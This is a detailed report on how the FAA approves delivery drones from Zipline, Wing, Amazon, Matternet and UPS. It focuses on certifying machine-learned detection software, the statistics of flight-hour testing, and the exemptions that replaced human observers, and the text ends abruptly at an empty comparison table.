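# Delivery drone regulation and the certification of machine-learned autonomy

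## Delivery drones, learned software and how aircraft are certified

A delivery drone is a small uncrewed aircraft that carries a package from a shop, warehouse or hospital store to a customer and flies back to its base. Zipline spent a decade flying blood and vaccines in Rwanda and Ghana before it turned to American suburbs. It has made more than 2.5 million commercial deliveries, according to Scientific American's *Drone delivery has reached America's backyards*. Wing, an offshoot of Google, has made almost half a million, and Amazon's Prime Air about 16,000.

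These aircraft fly beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), meaning nobody operating the drone can see it directly. The pilot of a light aircraft avoids other aircraft largely by looking out of the window. A drone has to rely on sensors and software instead, and some of that software is made up of learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Regulators developed their methods for approving aircraft software with written rules in mind, and those methods fit learned components poorly.

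### A delivery from launch to return

*Estimated Noise Levels for Amazon Prime Air MK30 Drone* (2025), a study by the consultancy Environmental Science Associates, gives the most detailed public timetable of a delivery flight. Amazon's MK30 rises vertically to 115 feet (35 metres) in 15 seconds, switches to forward flight and cruises at about 200 feet and 58 knots (108 km/h) along a predefined route. Near the customer it slows to a hover at 140 feet, descends to 13 feet in 27 seconds, drops the package and climbs away. It returns at about 345 feet and lands on a pad at the depot.

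Software plans the route before take-off. Zipline vice-president Kyle Madonia told Software Engineering Daily (2026) that a set of online services checks battery levels, distance and the other orders waiting, then turns each order into a mission. Wing's traffic-management software plans a path around obstacles and within regulatory limits. Each Wing aircraft also checks its own systems and blocks the take-off if it finds a fault. Neither company says whether it uses a learned component at this stage, but ordinary code is good at planning a path over a known map. Zipline's fault alarms are more clearly ordinary code, because staff set a threshold for a reading and the software withdraws the drone from service when the reading crosses it.

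Once the drone is under way, the harder problem is other aircraft. A drone finds them and keeps away from them using sensors and software that engineers call detect and avoid. Many aircraft make this easy by broadcasting their position in a radio signal called ADS-B, which ordinary code can read. Wing (2024) described drones and pilots monitoring these broadcasts together around Dallas, where most conventional aircraft must carry ADS-B equipment, and mentioned no learned detector. The software could delay a take-off, adjust a flight path or land the drone.

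ADS-B is no help with a non-cooperative aircraft, one that does not broadcast its position. Zipline puts the share at about 30 per cent of the small private planes that its drones may meet, and it chose to find them by sound. The company's own account, in sUAS News' *Zipline* (2023), describes a chain of four steps:

1. Eight thin microphones along the wing record the same sound at slightly different moments, and a calculation called beamforming turns the differences into a direction. This is geometry, and a programmer can write it down.
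2. Deep-learning models pick out the sound of, for example, a propeller aircraft from the rush of air over the wing.
3. A tracker maintains a cloud of hypotheses about where the aircraft is, how fast it is moving and what type it is, and drops the unlikely ones as more sound arrives. The description resembles a particle filter, a statistical technique that engineers normally code by hand.
4. Planning software selects one of a few actions: hold course, deviate or return home.

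On this account, only one component is confirmed to be learned, though every later step depends on its output. A rival firm, SARA, disputes Zipline's story of the invention and has sued over a patent. Amazon chose a visual system. According to Amazon, the MK30's perception system uses machine learning to identify people, animals, obstacles and other aircraft, and its cameras help assess whether the drone should take evasive action. Amazon does not explain whether a written rule or a trained model then selects the manoeuvre.

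The software has to find clear ground in the customer's garden. Under Amazon's safety guidance, no person, animal or object should be within 16.4 feet (5 metres) of the delivery point. For an earlier drone, Amazon's *A drone program taking flight* described two checks running in parallel. One was stereo vision, which works out distances by comparing views of the same scene, and the other used algorithms that Amazon had trained to detect people and animals from above. Using both helps because they should fail on different scenes. Wing is the most explicit of these companies about using learned software. Its sensors build a three-dimensional map of the ground, and Wing's *Do delivery drones have cameras?* adds that "learned computer vision models" label what lies below as road, tree or some other object. Zipline's drone stays some 300 feet up and lowers a pod on a line. The pod steers itself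 with two infrared cameras and a colour camera, and a Zipline engineer told Scientific American that it can distinguish flat concrete from a flat swimming pool. That sounds like a trained classifier, but Zipline did not confirm this in the article.

According to *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, in the aviation magazine FLYING, if something goes wrong, the MK30 changes to vertical flight and its perception system scans for a clear landing spot. That system contains learned components, so the emergency landing probably depends on them too. Wing's drones head for preferred landing zones, and Wing's *Our commitment to a safer way to deliver* gives trees and fields as examples. A Wing pilot can also order the landing.

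Amazon adds a run-time monitor, which is a simpler, separately checked system that takes over when a complex component leaves safe limits. A separate computer tracks the MK30's main flight-control algorithm and can pass control to a backup, which flies the drone home. This protects against a faulty controller, but Amazon describes no equivalent check on the perception software. A controller that works correctly will still fly the drone into an object that the cameras missed.

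The companies therefore confirm that they use learned components to detect aircraft (Zipline, Amazon) and to read the ground (Wing, Amazon). Their accounts do not include error rates, the make-up of the training data or network designs. Zipline reports millions of simulated scenarios and tens of thousands of test encounters with aircraft flown by hired pilots, but not how many of those aircraft its system missed. Madonia said that Zipline prepares new flight software about every six weeks and tests it in simulation and at test sites, but did not identify which parts are learned.

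### The approvals behind one flight

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator in the United States, has no single licence for drone delivery, so an operator needs several permissions.

Part 107, the rule for drones under 55 pounds, requires the crew to keep the aircraft in sight unless they have a waiver. Even with a waiver, FAA's *Package Delivery by Drone (Part 135)* explains, a small drone may carry other people's property for pay beyond visual line of sight only if its operator holds an air carrier certificate under Part 135. Delivery companies therefore use the waiver mostly for test flights while they work toward that certificate. The MK30, which weighs up to 83 pounds, is too heavy for Part 107.

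An exemption is permission to depart from a named rule, usually under listed conditions. Delivery companies need many because Congress and the FAA wrote the rules for aircraft with people inside. The exemption that makes BVLOS flight possible is from section 91.113(b), which requires pilots to see and avoid other aircraft. Others cover administrative rules, such as the requirement to carry flight manuals on board. When UPS Flight Forward, the parcel company's drone arm, asked for changes to its exemption in March 2023, the FAA listed 26 sections from which the company already had relief. In return, the company had accepted a list of conditions numbered up to at least 63.

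A type certificate is the regulator's finding that an aircraft design meets the safety requirements for it. Each aircraft built to that design then needs its own airworthiness certificate. Under section 44807 of the federal transport code, however, the FAA can exempt a drone from needing an airworthiness certificate. The exemption matters for software because aviation regulators have traditionally examined software most closely during design certification. An operator using the exemption instead submits material such as a plan of its operating area, a ground risk assessment and a collision avoidance strategy.

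The operator certificate concerns whether the company has the people, manuals and procedures to fly safely. Part 135 applicants go through five phases. They describe the intended operation and the aircraft, and show that they comply with each rule or petition for an exemption from it. The FAA then inspects their facilities, tests their flight and maintenance procedures, and gives their pilots practical tests. Wing became the first certified drone operator in April 2019, and Drone Express became the seventh in April 2025. The FAA's *Drone Normalization* (2026) still gives the total as seven.

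The last step is for the FAA to issue operations specifications, which name the area where a company may fly. The FAA's *Final Programmatic Environmental Assessment, Finding of No Significant Impact* (2026) identifies this as the approval that allows flights to begin. An environmental review must come first. The FAA used to conduct one for each proposal and completed more than 20, but the 2026 assessment covers the whole country, for hubs averaging up to 1,150 deliveries a day. It focuses mainly on noise. Local zoning rules also apply.

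A proposed rule, Part 108, would replace much of this case-by-case work. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the rule was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, four days before its legal deadline. The FAA expects deliveries under the rule to start one to two years after it issues the final text, so for now operators fly under the older permissions.

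### How engineers assure conventional software

DO-178C, published by the American standards body RTCA in December 2011, is the usual means of compliance for software on certified aircraft. A means of compliance is a method that the regulator accepts as showing that a requirement is met. Engineers first assess what would happen if the software failed, then assign it a level from A to E on that basis. The level determines how many objectives the developer must satisfy and how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code, a measure known as code coverage.

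| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Code coverage that the tests must reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | As level B, and each condition alone can change a decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | As level C, and every decision goes both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement runs |
| D | Minor | 26 | None |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | None |

Suppose a drone must descend whenever an aircraft broadcasting ADS-B is within 1,000 metres and getting closer. At the stricter levels, engineers trace that requirement to a detailed software requirement, then to the lines of code that make the two comparisons, and then to the tests that check them. They also trace every line of code back to a requirement that justifies it. Three tests are enough for level A coverage of this decision. The drone should descend when an aircraft is near and closing, but not when it is near and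 receding or far away and closing. Comparing the first result with each of the others shows that each condition independently affects the decision.

The two techniques support each other. If a line of code never runs during the tests, either a test is missing or the program contains something nobody asked for. An engineer can find either problem by reading.

### A network that recognises a light aircraft

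A drone can use a camera and a neural network to detect an aircraft that does not broadcast its position. The requirement might be to detect a light aircraft at 1,000 metres, in daylight, in at least 95 encounters out of 100. The program multiplies the brightness values of the image by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, sets negative sums to zero and repeats this through many layers. This produces a score, and the program reports an aircraft if the score is above some threshold. A programmer wrote those operations, but a training procedure set the weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the scores on a collection of labelled photographs were mostly right.

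When this program processes one photograph of empty sky, every multiplication and addition in the code runs. Some sums will be positive and some negative, so the instruction that sets negatives to zero is tested in both cases. A second photograph, with an aircraft in it, takes the score over the threshold. For a simple program of this kind, these two photographs achieve full code coverage, but the engineers still don't know whether it would detect a white Cessna in front of a white cloud.

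Tracing requirements to their implementation works no better. In the ADS-B code, an engineer can point to the comparison that enforces the 1,000 metres. A network may have millions of weights, and inspecting them will not reveal which are used to detect pale aircraft, or aircraft seen head-on. The FAA accepts in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) that the links from requirement to implementation are "broken" here, and concedes on its *Technical Discipline* page that the safety of machine learning "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

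Conventional assurance can still establish that the onboard computer does the network's arithmetic correctly and on time, but the evidence that the weights are good is largely statistical. If a network misses a fraction *p* of aircraft, the chance that it misses none in *n* independent encounters is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a miss rate of one in 1,000 and 3,000 encounters, that chance is about 5 per cent. So 3,000 encounters without a miss would justify roughly 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below one in 1,000.

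The calculation is weakest in its assumption that the test encounters are independent, and in a second assumption, missing from the formula, that they resemble those the drone will meet. A thousand frames from one video count as little more than one encounter. The result also holds only within the operating domain that the tests sampled, meaning the stated conditions of weather, light, terrain and traffic in which the system is meant to work. For example, tests in Arizona sunshine provide little evidence of how the system will perform in Michigan drizzle.

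For small drones, the formal conflict with DO-178C may be less severe than this suggests. The FAA's roadmap suggests level D for small-drone systems whose failure could lead to loss of control, and level D does not require code coverage. But a lower level only reduces the paperwork for the applicant. It does not show whether the network detects the Cessna, and missing the Cessna endangers the people inside it, which is more serious than a small drone coming down in a field.

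### Frozen and continually learning models

All of this evidence applies to one particular set of weights. If the developer freezes the model before flight, every drone in the fleet flies with the same weights that passed the tests. The developer can still collect data in service, retrain the model on the ground and issue an update, but the update is a new model and needs its own evidence. With ordinary code, engineers can often retest only what a changed line affects. Retraining can shift every weight at once, so a network that improves on helicopters may get worse on gliders, and it is safest to rerun the whole test set. On a six-week release cycle like Zipline's, that could mean rerunning it eight or nine times a year.

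A model that keeps learning in service adjusts its weights as the drone operates. Two initially identical drones would end up with different models, and after a few weeks neither would match the version the developer tested. A regulator would have to approve the learning process itself, with some guarantee about every model it might produce. The FAA calls frozen models "learned AI" and changing ones "learning AI". In 2024 it gave learning AI a lower priority, expecting it to remain a research topic for more than three years. Operators do not seem to be pushing for it. Amazon, Wing and Zipline all write of trained models, and none of them, in these accounts, describes a drone that keeps learning in flight.

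## Certifying a drone design by flight hours: Matternet and Zipline

In November 2020 the FAA proposed a way to certify small drones that avoids most of the difficulty of tracing requirements into a neural network's weights. The manufacturer freezes the design and flies it for a required number of hours. The FAA then judges the aircraft as a whole by whether it completed those hours without a serious failure.

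The first ten designs included the Matternet M2 and the Zipline Sparrow. The M2 is a quadcopter with a maximum weight of 29 pounds (13 kg), including 4 pounds of cargo. The Sparrow is a fixed-wing aircraft that drops its package by parachute. AVweb's *First Drone Earns FAA Type Certificate* reports that the M2 became the first non-military drone with an FAA type certificate in September 2022, after four years of evaluation. The Sparrow never received a type certificate.

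### Criteria for one design at a time

The FAA has standing airworthiness standards for categories such as small aeroplanes and helicopters, but none for delivery drones. Section 21.17(b) of its regulations lets the agency treat an unusual aircraft as a "special class" and either borrow suitable parts of the existing standards or write new criteria that give an equivalent level of safety. The FAA does this separately for each design. The FAA's *Certification for Advanced Operations Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* shows that the agency published final criteria for Amazon's MK27-2 in January 2022 and for the M2 and the Sparrow a month later.

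FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2022) for the Amazon drone is especially useful because it includes the agency's replies to 27 commenters. The FAA proposed all three sets of criteria on the same day, and the required tests in FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2020) for the M2 begin with the same items as Amazon's. The Amazon criteria are therefore a good guide to the other two sets, though details may differ.

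Only drones that the FAA considers low-risk can use this route. ASSURE's *Establish Risk-Based Thresholds for Approvals Needed to Certify UAS for Safe Operation* (2022), an FAA-funded university study, lists the conditions. The drone must stay below 400 feet and away from open-air crowds and known icing. One pilot may control at most 20 aircraft. The drone's kinetic energy may not exceed 25,000 foot-pounds (34 kilojoules). This limit is generous, since a fully loaded M2 would have to fly at about 140 knots (260 km/h) to reach it.

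### What the manufacturer must fly

The main test is called "durability and reliability". Under Amazon's criteria, it must cover the full range of distances, weights, speeds, temperatures, winds and weather the manufacturer wants approved, including the worst combinations. The routes must resemble those the drone will fly in service. Flying the drone must not require exceptional skill, and mechanics may do only the maintenance the manual prescribes.

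The standards body ASTM turned these general demands into a list of the minimum flights required. Its *Standard Practice for Development of a Durability and Reliability Flight Demonstration Program* (2020) requires at least three aircraft, with hardware and software unchanged throughout. The standard reflects the FAA's 2020 means of compliance, which the agency later revised.

| Condition | Minimum demonstration in the ASTM standard |
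|---|---|
| Excess weight | Three flights at 105 per cent of maximum take-off weight |
| Weather | Three flights in any weather condition requested |
| Darkness | Three night flights |
| Wind | The maximum wind and gusts at least once |
| Several drones per pilot | One complete mission with the maximum number in the air together |
| Motor failure | One shutdown in a critical phase of flight |
| Lost radio link | One cut in each of take-off, landing and the changes to and from forward flight |

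The manufacturer flies these cases as part of a larger total of flight hours. The FAA sets that total in the means of compliance, which ASTM lists as available to applicants. Neither Amazon's criteria nor the ASTM standard gives the figure. DroneXL (2022) reported that the M2 was tested over "thousands of flights" but gave no figure for hours.

The number of flight hours required depends on who might be under the drone. The FAA first proposed to tie the hours to population density and to limit each certified drone to the density it was tested for. It dropped the idea because population density measures where people live, and a drone endangers whoever is below it at the time. A route through a dense city might follow an empty greenway, while an industrial district with few residents might be full of workers at noon. The final criteria tie the hours to the operating environment the applicant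 describes, so a drone that sprays crops in the countryside needs fewer hours than the same drone delivering packages in a city. ASSURE found that applicants had trouble drafting budgets and test plans when the FAA changed this basis midway.

An applicant fails if the drone loses control, leaves its permitted area, makes an emergency landing outside the operator's recovery area or suffers a "loss of flight", which covers any collision or inability to complete the flight as planned. A drone that lands by parachute outside the recovery area still fails. The FAA told one commenter that no percentage of failures was acceptable. The Small UAV Coalition, a trade group, asked that a single failure not reset the count if the manufacturer found and fixed the cause. The criteria make no such allowance, although the FAA left the details to the means of compliance it would accept for each design.

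Near misses are not on the list. If a drone's detector fails to pick up a light aircraft and the drone passes 50 metres from it, the drone still completes its flight and the hour counts as a success.

### Three requirements for software

Amazon's criteria deal with software in a section called D&R.110, which has three requirements:

1. The applicant must verify by test all software that may affect the drone's safe operation.
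2. A configuration management system must track, control and preserve changes to the software throughout its life.
3. A problem reporting system must record defects and modifications.

The criteria never mention machine learning or training data, and they do not distinguish learned components from other code. A new set of weights would presumably count as a software change that the manufacturer must log. It is unclear whether the manufacturer must also keep the photographs or recordings used to train them.

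Two individual commenters asked the FAA to require DO-178C for critical software, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) suggested a structured development process. The FAA declined both. It said it would accept DO-178C as one option, but that evaluating the development process directly was "more detailed than what the FAA intended", since the flight tests were meant to evaluate the system as a whole. This approach removes an obstacle for neural networks, because no one has to trace requirements into their weights.

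The Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, asked the FAA to make detect and avoid compulsory. The agency also refused this request, saying there are several ways to reduce the risk of collision, including limits on where the drone flies. The pilot must be able to re-route the drone around a hazard, but the drone does not have to detect the hazard itself. A manufacturer that seeks approval for a detection system must demonstrate it by test, but the criteria do not specify a number of encounters or an acceptable miss rate.

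The M2 was not a demanding test of this approach. In FAA's *Exemption No. 18339D* (2023), UPS, which flies the M2, says the drone follows a route that staff upload before take-off, stays inside a geofence and releases a parachute if it leaves safe limits. Its pilot learns of other aircraft from people on the ground or from a ground radar. None of this requires a machine-learned component on the drone. The Sparrow would have been a better test if Zipline had sought approval for its sound-based detector.

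In July 2021 the FAA decided that a drone's type certificate would cover only the aircraft, not the control station or other ground equipment. A network would therefore be part of the certified design if it ran on the drone, but not if it ran on a computer at the depot. The FAA still sets minimum specifications for the ground equipment, and the drone must pass its tests with equipment that only just meets them.

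### What failure-free hours can show

If a drone fails at a constant rate of λ per flight hour, the chance that it flies *n* hours without a failure is e^(−λ*n*). Setting that chance to 0.05 and solving for λ gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, ln(20)/*n*, or about 3/*n*. At any higher rate, the chance of at least one failure in *n* hours would be more than 95 per cent.

A thousand flight hours without a failure therefore support a claim that the failure rate is no higher than 0.003 per hour, or one failure in 333 hours. The target for the most critical functions on an airliner is about one failure in a billion hours. Showing by testing alone that a drone meets that target would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years for a thousand drones flying day and night.

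The same mathematics can allow for a failure. With one failure in *n* hours, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so a manufacturer could still support a rate of 0.003 failures per hour by flying about 1,600 hours instead of 1,000. Statistically, the Small UAV Coalition had a point, but a manufacturer normally responds to a failure by changing the drone, and the earlier hours then belong to a different design.

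Test results would also be misleading if a manufacturer could keep starting again and report only the last attempt. A drone with a true failure rate of 0.003 per hour has only a 5 per cent chance of passing a single 1,000-hour test, but a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. To guard against this, Amazon's criteria require the test report to include every flight an aircraft makes once its testing has begun.

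The 3/*n* rule also assumes that conditions in service match those in the test. If 20 of the 1,000 clean hours were in rain, the bound for rain alone is 3/20, or 0.15 per hour, which is 50 times weaker than the bound for all 1,000 hours. The ASTM minimum of three flights in a weather condition provides even less assurance, because after three successes the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance of failure is 63 per cent per flight. If no test flights were in snow, the test provides no bound for snow.

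The FAA limits the drone to the conditions covered by its tests. If the manufacturer does not seek approval for snow, for example, the flight manual must prohibit flight into known snow. This works only for conditions that somebody has thought to list. The criteria include wind, temperature, weather and darkness, which affect motors, batteries and cameras. They omit the angle of the sun, the colour of the ground and the type of aircraft in view, which may also affect a camera-based detector.

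Finally, the rule assumes that the software stays the same. Zipline releases new software every six weeks, so collecting 1,000 hours on each version before the next one arrived would take three drones flying eight hours every day. A large company could afford this, but the flights would establish only the 0.003 bound, and only when the version was about to be replaced. The hours flown on earlier versions would be little help if the update included a retrained network.

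EASA warned the FAA that a test with many flight hours would limit changes to the design. The FAA replied that the usual rules for changing a type certificate applied and that it was still developing procedures for drones. DroneXL's *Matternet's Advancements in the Drone Industry with FAA UAS Type Certification* (2023) reported the first amendment to a drone's type certificate, which covered hardware and software changes to the M2 and came 14 months after the original certificate. The FAA had approved an earlier package of M2 software changes in 27 days under UPS's exemption.

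### The whole aircraft against the billion-hour argument

Engineers had argued over this kind of evidence long before delivery drones. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed that no practical amount of testing could demonstrate the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs. They also considered whether engineers could avoid this problem by building several versions of a program and multiplying their small chances of failure together. The multiplication is valid only if the versions fail independently, and testing for independence at such low rates would also take an impractical number of hours.

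Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If an assessor knows only that a system has run for *t* hours without a failure, there is only an even chance that it will run for another *t* hours without one. A fleet of 100 drones, each flying ten hours a day, covers 1,000 hours in a day. If a failure-free 1,000-hour test were the only evidence for the design, there would be an even chance of a failure on the fleet's first day of service.

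The FAA justifies whole-aircraft testing by arguing that these drones do not need to be as reliable as airliners. They are small and carry nobody, and the agency considered the safety analysis it requires for conventional aircraft inappropriate for them. Whole-aircraft testing also has an advantage over inspecting parts, because it can reveal faults that appear only in combination, such as a cold battery that cannot supply enough power for a landing in gusty wind. It also treats all technologies alike, which is useful when one of them has no agreed inspection method.

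Flying for a set number of hours is an established test. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, in *21.A.35 Flight Tests*, asks for at least 300 hours on an aircraft with a new type of turbine engine. Those hours support an upper bound of only 0.01 failures per hour, but the aircraft must also meet detailed design standards. For the drones, the FAA dropped much of the other evidence and relied more on flight hours.

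How much flight hours can prove about a drone's safety depends on the danger in question, and the first is to people on the ground. Suppose that a drone fails 0.003 times an hour, and that each failure causes a crash that strikes an area of 10 square metres. Over a city with 2,000 people per square kilometre, all outdoors, it would hit someone about once in 17,000 flight hours. Over farmland with ten people per square kilometre, it would hit someone about once in 3.3 million hours. The city operator would therefore need 200 times as many failure-free hours to show the same level of safety. These assumptions are crude, and roofs, parachutes and careful routes all reduce the risk, but the comparison shows why the FAA demands more flying for cities. It also suggests that 1,000 hours could be respectable evidence for a rural drone but poor evidence for an urban one.

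The criteria also require some evidence that does not depend on flight hours. The manufacturer has to cause likely failures deliberately, by stopping a motor or cutting the radio link or GPS, and show that the drone stays under control and inside its operating area. One well-chosen test of this kind may provide more evidence than many uneventful flights. Perception errors are harder to stage. A tester can switch off a motor, but a network that overlooks an aircraft is still running normally, with no fault to detect.

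Hours flown by the whole aircraft are weak evidence that a drone can avoid collisions with other aircraft. If the drone meets a non-cooperative aircraft once every 100 hours, which is probably an overestimate, a 1,000-hour test includes ten encounters. Even if the drone detected all ten, its true miss rate could be as high as 26 per cent. The FAA's low-risk label doesn't address this danger, because it is based on the drone's own size and use, and the people most at risk are in the other aircraft.

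Testing the detector separately is far more efficient, because engineers can arrange encounters instead of waiting for them. If a detector missed none in 30,000 independent encounters, the upper bound on its miss rate would be one in 10,000. At one encounter per 100 flight hours, ordinary deliveries would take 3 million hours to provide the same evidence. Littlewood and Strigini's objection still applies to extreme claims, but this level of evidence is useful. Judging the whole aircraft by its behaviour is reasonable for failures that would show up in routine flying, but a detector for rare encounters needs its own test with its own pass mark, and the criteria do not set one.

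### Who holds a certificate

The M2's certificate was not followed by the "shift away from exemptions and waivers" that Matternet's Jim O'Sullivan said it signalled when it was issued. In July 2026 the trade site DRONELIFE still described Matternet as the only holder of an FAA type certificate for a delivery drone, which would mean that the Sparrow and the aircraft of Wing and Amazon had none. Outside delivery, Airobotics received a certificate in 2023 for its Optimus 1-EX, a security and inspection drone from the same group of ten applicants.

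Delay seems to be a large part of the explanation. ASSURE's researchers followed several manufacturers for 23 months and saw none of them finish. The FAA had first suggested the process would take 90 days, but after two and a half years only a few companies had reached the critical flight tests, to the researchers' knowledge. Document reviews sometimes took more than three months, and the FAA changed templates after applicants had used them. It also began to require detailed drawings of parts bought from suppliers, and some manufacturers had no right to obtain those drawings. Some manufacturers dropped out. Many applicants were new to aviation and underestimated the work, but one with experience supplying the military also found the process too burdensome for a low-risk product.

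The larger delivery companies had similar waits. Amazon applied in October 2017 and received its final criteria in January 2022. Wing applied for its Hummingbird in September 2018, and its criteria took effect in February 2024, according to the Federal Register's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2024). The criteria only set out what each company still had to prove to get a type certificate. Amazon's apply only to the MK27-2, and the company has since moved to the MK30, which would need a new application. These companies could meanwhile fly under exemptions without a type certificate, so they had less reason to finish certification. The proposed Part 108 would weaken the incentive further by accepting a manufacturer's declaration instead of a type certificate.

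## American exemptions that let detection systems replace human observers

Amazon, Wing and Zipline fly drones without type certificates in the United States, under a Part 135 air carrier certificate and a set of exemptions. For years the FAA usually granted those exemptions on the expensive condition that the operator post visual observers, people on the ground who watch the sky for other aircraft. UPS Flight Forward, for example, needed enough observers to watch a radius of at least 2 miles (3.2 km) around the drone throughout its flight.

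In 2023 and 2024 the FAA allowed UPS, Zipline and Amazon to use electronic detection instead of human observers. UPS used ground radar, Zipline put microphones on its drone, and Amazon used an onboard optical system. In at least Zipline's case, a machine-learned component took over a safety task from a person.

### What the FAA examines in an operator

The five phases of Part 135 certification are the same for business jets and drones:

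1. In pre-application, the company tells the FAA what it wants to fly and how.
2. In the formal application, it submits its manuals. According to FAA's *General Requirements for Certification*, a company that wants a standard certificate must also name a director of operations, a chief pilot and a director of maintenance.
3. Design assessment is, despite its name, a review of documents. FAA's *14 CFR Part 135 Certification Process* explains that inspectors check the company's manuals in depth against the regulations and safe operating practice.
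4. In performance assessment, inspectors watch the company at work. FAA's *Introduction to Certification*, a guide for air carriers in general, adds that the company must operate an aircraft in this phase and pass proving tests.
5. In the administrative phase, the FAA issues the certificate and the operations specifications.

The FAA offers four kinds of certificate. The smallest allows one pilot, a "basic" certificate allows up to five pilots and five aircraft, and a standard certificate has no size limit, although the FAA must still authorise each type of operation.

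In these phases, the FAA examines the company. The list of requirements in the FAA's *14 CFR Part 135 Air Carrier and Operator Certification* includes insurance, maintenance, drug testing, dangerous goods and staff training, but has no heading for software. The FAA reviews the detection system only when the company asks for an exemption from the see-and-avoid rule, section 91.113(b).

### UPS: a radar and a remote pilot

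In March 2023 UPS asked to move its pilots to a control centre in Kentucky, from which they would fly Matternet M2 drones in North Carolina, Florida and Ohio. On some routes a Raytheon radar called Skylar would replace human observers, starting at The Villages in Florida. The M2's existing type certificate covered only the aircraft.

The FAA's reply of September 2023 includes UPS's account of three rounds of testing. In Phase 1, testers checked the radar against the relevant parts of DO-381, an RTCA standard for ground-based surveillance. UPS reported accurate positions, continuous tracks and few false tracks. In Phase 2a, the testers added the drone and its pilot and measured how long each step took. They then recommended flying the drone lower and removing the radar observer from the crew. In Phase 2b, they tested whether the pilot's avoiding manoeuvres worked.

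The pilot sees other aircraft as icons on a screen:

| Alert | What it means | What the pilot must do |
|---|---|---|
| Blue icon | The radar has detected an aircraft | Nothing yet |
| White icon | The aircraft is heading for the zone where alerts begin | Nothing yet |
| Yellow icon and "caution, caution" | The aircraft is in that zone but should stay well clear | Nothing yet |
| Red icon and "warning, warning" | The aircraft is in that zone and will not stay well clear | Manoeuvre |

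The pilot may act before the red alert, but has only four commands: hold, reverse course, resume and emergency land.

UPS defines well clear as at least 250 feet (76 metres) vertically or 2,000 feet (610 metres) horizontally from the drone. Its drones cruise at about 275 feet, so an aircraft at 600 feet can pass overhead and still be well clear. An aircraft at 500 feet would be only 225 feet above the drone, so it must stay at least 2,000 feet away horizontally.

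Nothing in UPS's description of the radar or the display suggests a learned component, and a person decides whether to manoeuvre. The exemption removed fewer people than its purpose suggests, because UPS must still station "ground support crew" on its radar routes to inspect the drone, load packages and look for new obstacles or bad weather. They do everything the observers did except watch for aircraft. If the radar fails, UPS must bring back the observers or stop flying.

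The FAA gave several reasons for agreeing. UPS's test data indicated that the radar was at least as safe as observers, who can become tired or distracted. The drones would stay below 400 feet, where few crewed aircraft fly except near airports, and UPS would publish a notice to pilots at least 24 hours before flying. The exemption did not approve the radar itself, so UPS had to obtain separate approval for it before flying without observers.

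### Zipline: microphones and a summary grant

Zipline received its exemption on 18 September 2023, 12 days after UPS. FAA (2023) announced that the company could deliver around Salt Lake City without observers, and the trade press reported that the approval also covered Bentonville, Arkansas.

Inside Unmanned Systems' *FAA Authorizes Zipline for BVLOS Flights* describes this decision as apparently the first "summary grant", in which the FAA relies on its reasoning in earlier cases. The agency told Zipline that it had already granted exemptions in circumstances "similar in material respects", and cited those given to UPS and Matternet.

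Zipline sought relief from the same see-and-avoid rule, also for small drones below 400 feet. According to FreightWaves' *Zipline secures key operational approval for drone package deliveries*, Zipline's approval came with 95 conditions that mirrored those for the other companies. UPS's approval also has 95 conditions.

The two systems have little in common technically. UPS's radar shows aircraft to a pilot, who decides what to do. Zipline's drone uses deep-learning models to detect other aircraft by sound, and its onboard software can then change course. The conditions of Zipline's exemption still make the pilot in command responsible for steering the drone well clear of other aircraft.

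Detecting aircraft by sound also involves a delay that radar does not have. FreightWaves gives the microphones' range as up to 2 miles, the same radius that UPS's observers had to watch. Sound takes about nine seconds to travel that far, and a light aircraft at 120 mph covers nearly a third of a mile in that time. If the aircraft is flying straight at a drone doing 60 mph, the two will be 2,000 feet apart about 26 seconds after the microphones first pick it up. The tracker takes some of that time to locate the aircraft. A quieter aircraft, such as a glider, would presumably be detected later, leaving less time.

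Zipline's evidence for the system, described in sUAS News, came from simulations and test flights with hired pilots. Its engineers varied the wind, the terrain, the drone's route, the type of aircraft and its angle of approach. They then compared the simulated results with data from the flights. The comparison matters because a simulation is useful only if it predicts what the real microphones will detect.

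The Air Line Pilots Association and the National Agricultural Aviation Association, which represents crop-spraying operators, objected that Zipline had not shown its system to be as safe as observers. The FAA replied that the system and the conditions together were sufficient. If Zipline's conditions match UPS's on this point, Zipline needed a separate approval for the detector, and the FAA made the technical judgement out of public view during that approval process.

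### Amazon: a demonstration with real aircraft

Amazon asked for the same relief for its MK27-2 drone in a petition that the FAA summarized in August 2023 (*Petition for Exemption; Summary of Petition Received; Amazon Prime Air*). Warwick describes the detection system as optical in *Amazon Prime Air Deploys Onboard Detect-And-Avoid For Drones*. The FAA gave its approval in late May 2024, as Hadero (2024) reported in *Amazon gets FAA approval to expand Prime Air drone deliveries*.

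Amazon says it told the FAA how it had designed the system, how it would operate and maintain it, and how it had checked that the system met its requirements. The company then flew the drone near aeroplanes, helicopters and a hot-air balloon while FAA inspectors watched, and the drone steered away from each. Amazon also submitted analysis and test data, which it did not publish.

The balloon was a good choice because it is slow, often silent and shaped unlike an aeroplane, so a detector trained mostly on aeroplanes could easily miss it. But a demonstration shows only that the system works in the cases the inspectors watched. Even if they had watched 30 independent encounters without a miss, the true miss rate could still have been nearly 10 per cent. Amazon has not said how many encounters they watched. Any stronger evidence must have come from the unpublished test data.

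Amazon's account of the MK27-2 approval does not mention machine learning, but the company says its newer MK30 uses it to identify other aircraft. Flying's *Amazon Delivery Drones Take Flight in Arizona With FAA Approval* reports that the FAA cleared the MK30 to fly out of its pilots' sight near Phoenix. The FAA has therefore approved flights that depend on a machine-learned optical detector, even if the MK27-2 did not use one. The MK30 later had several crashes.

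| | UPS | Zipline | Amazon |
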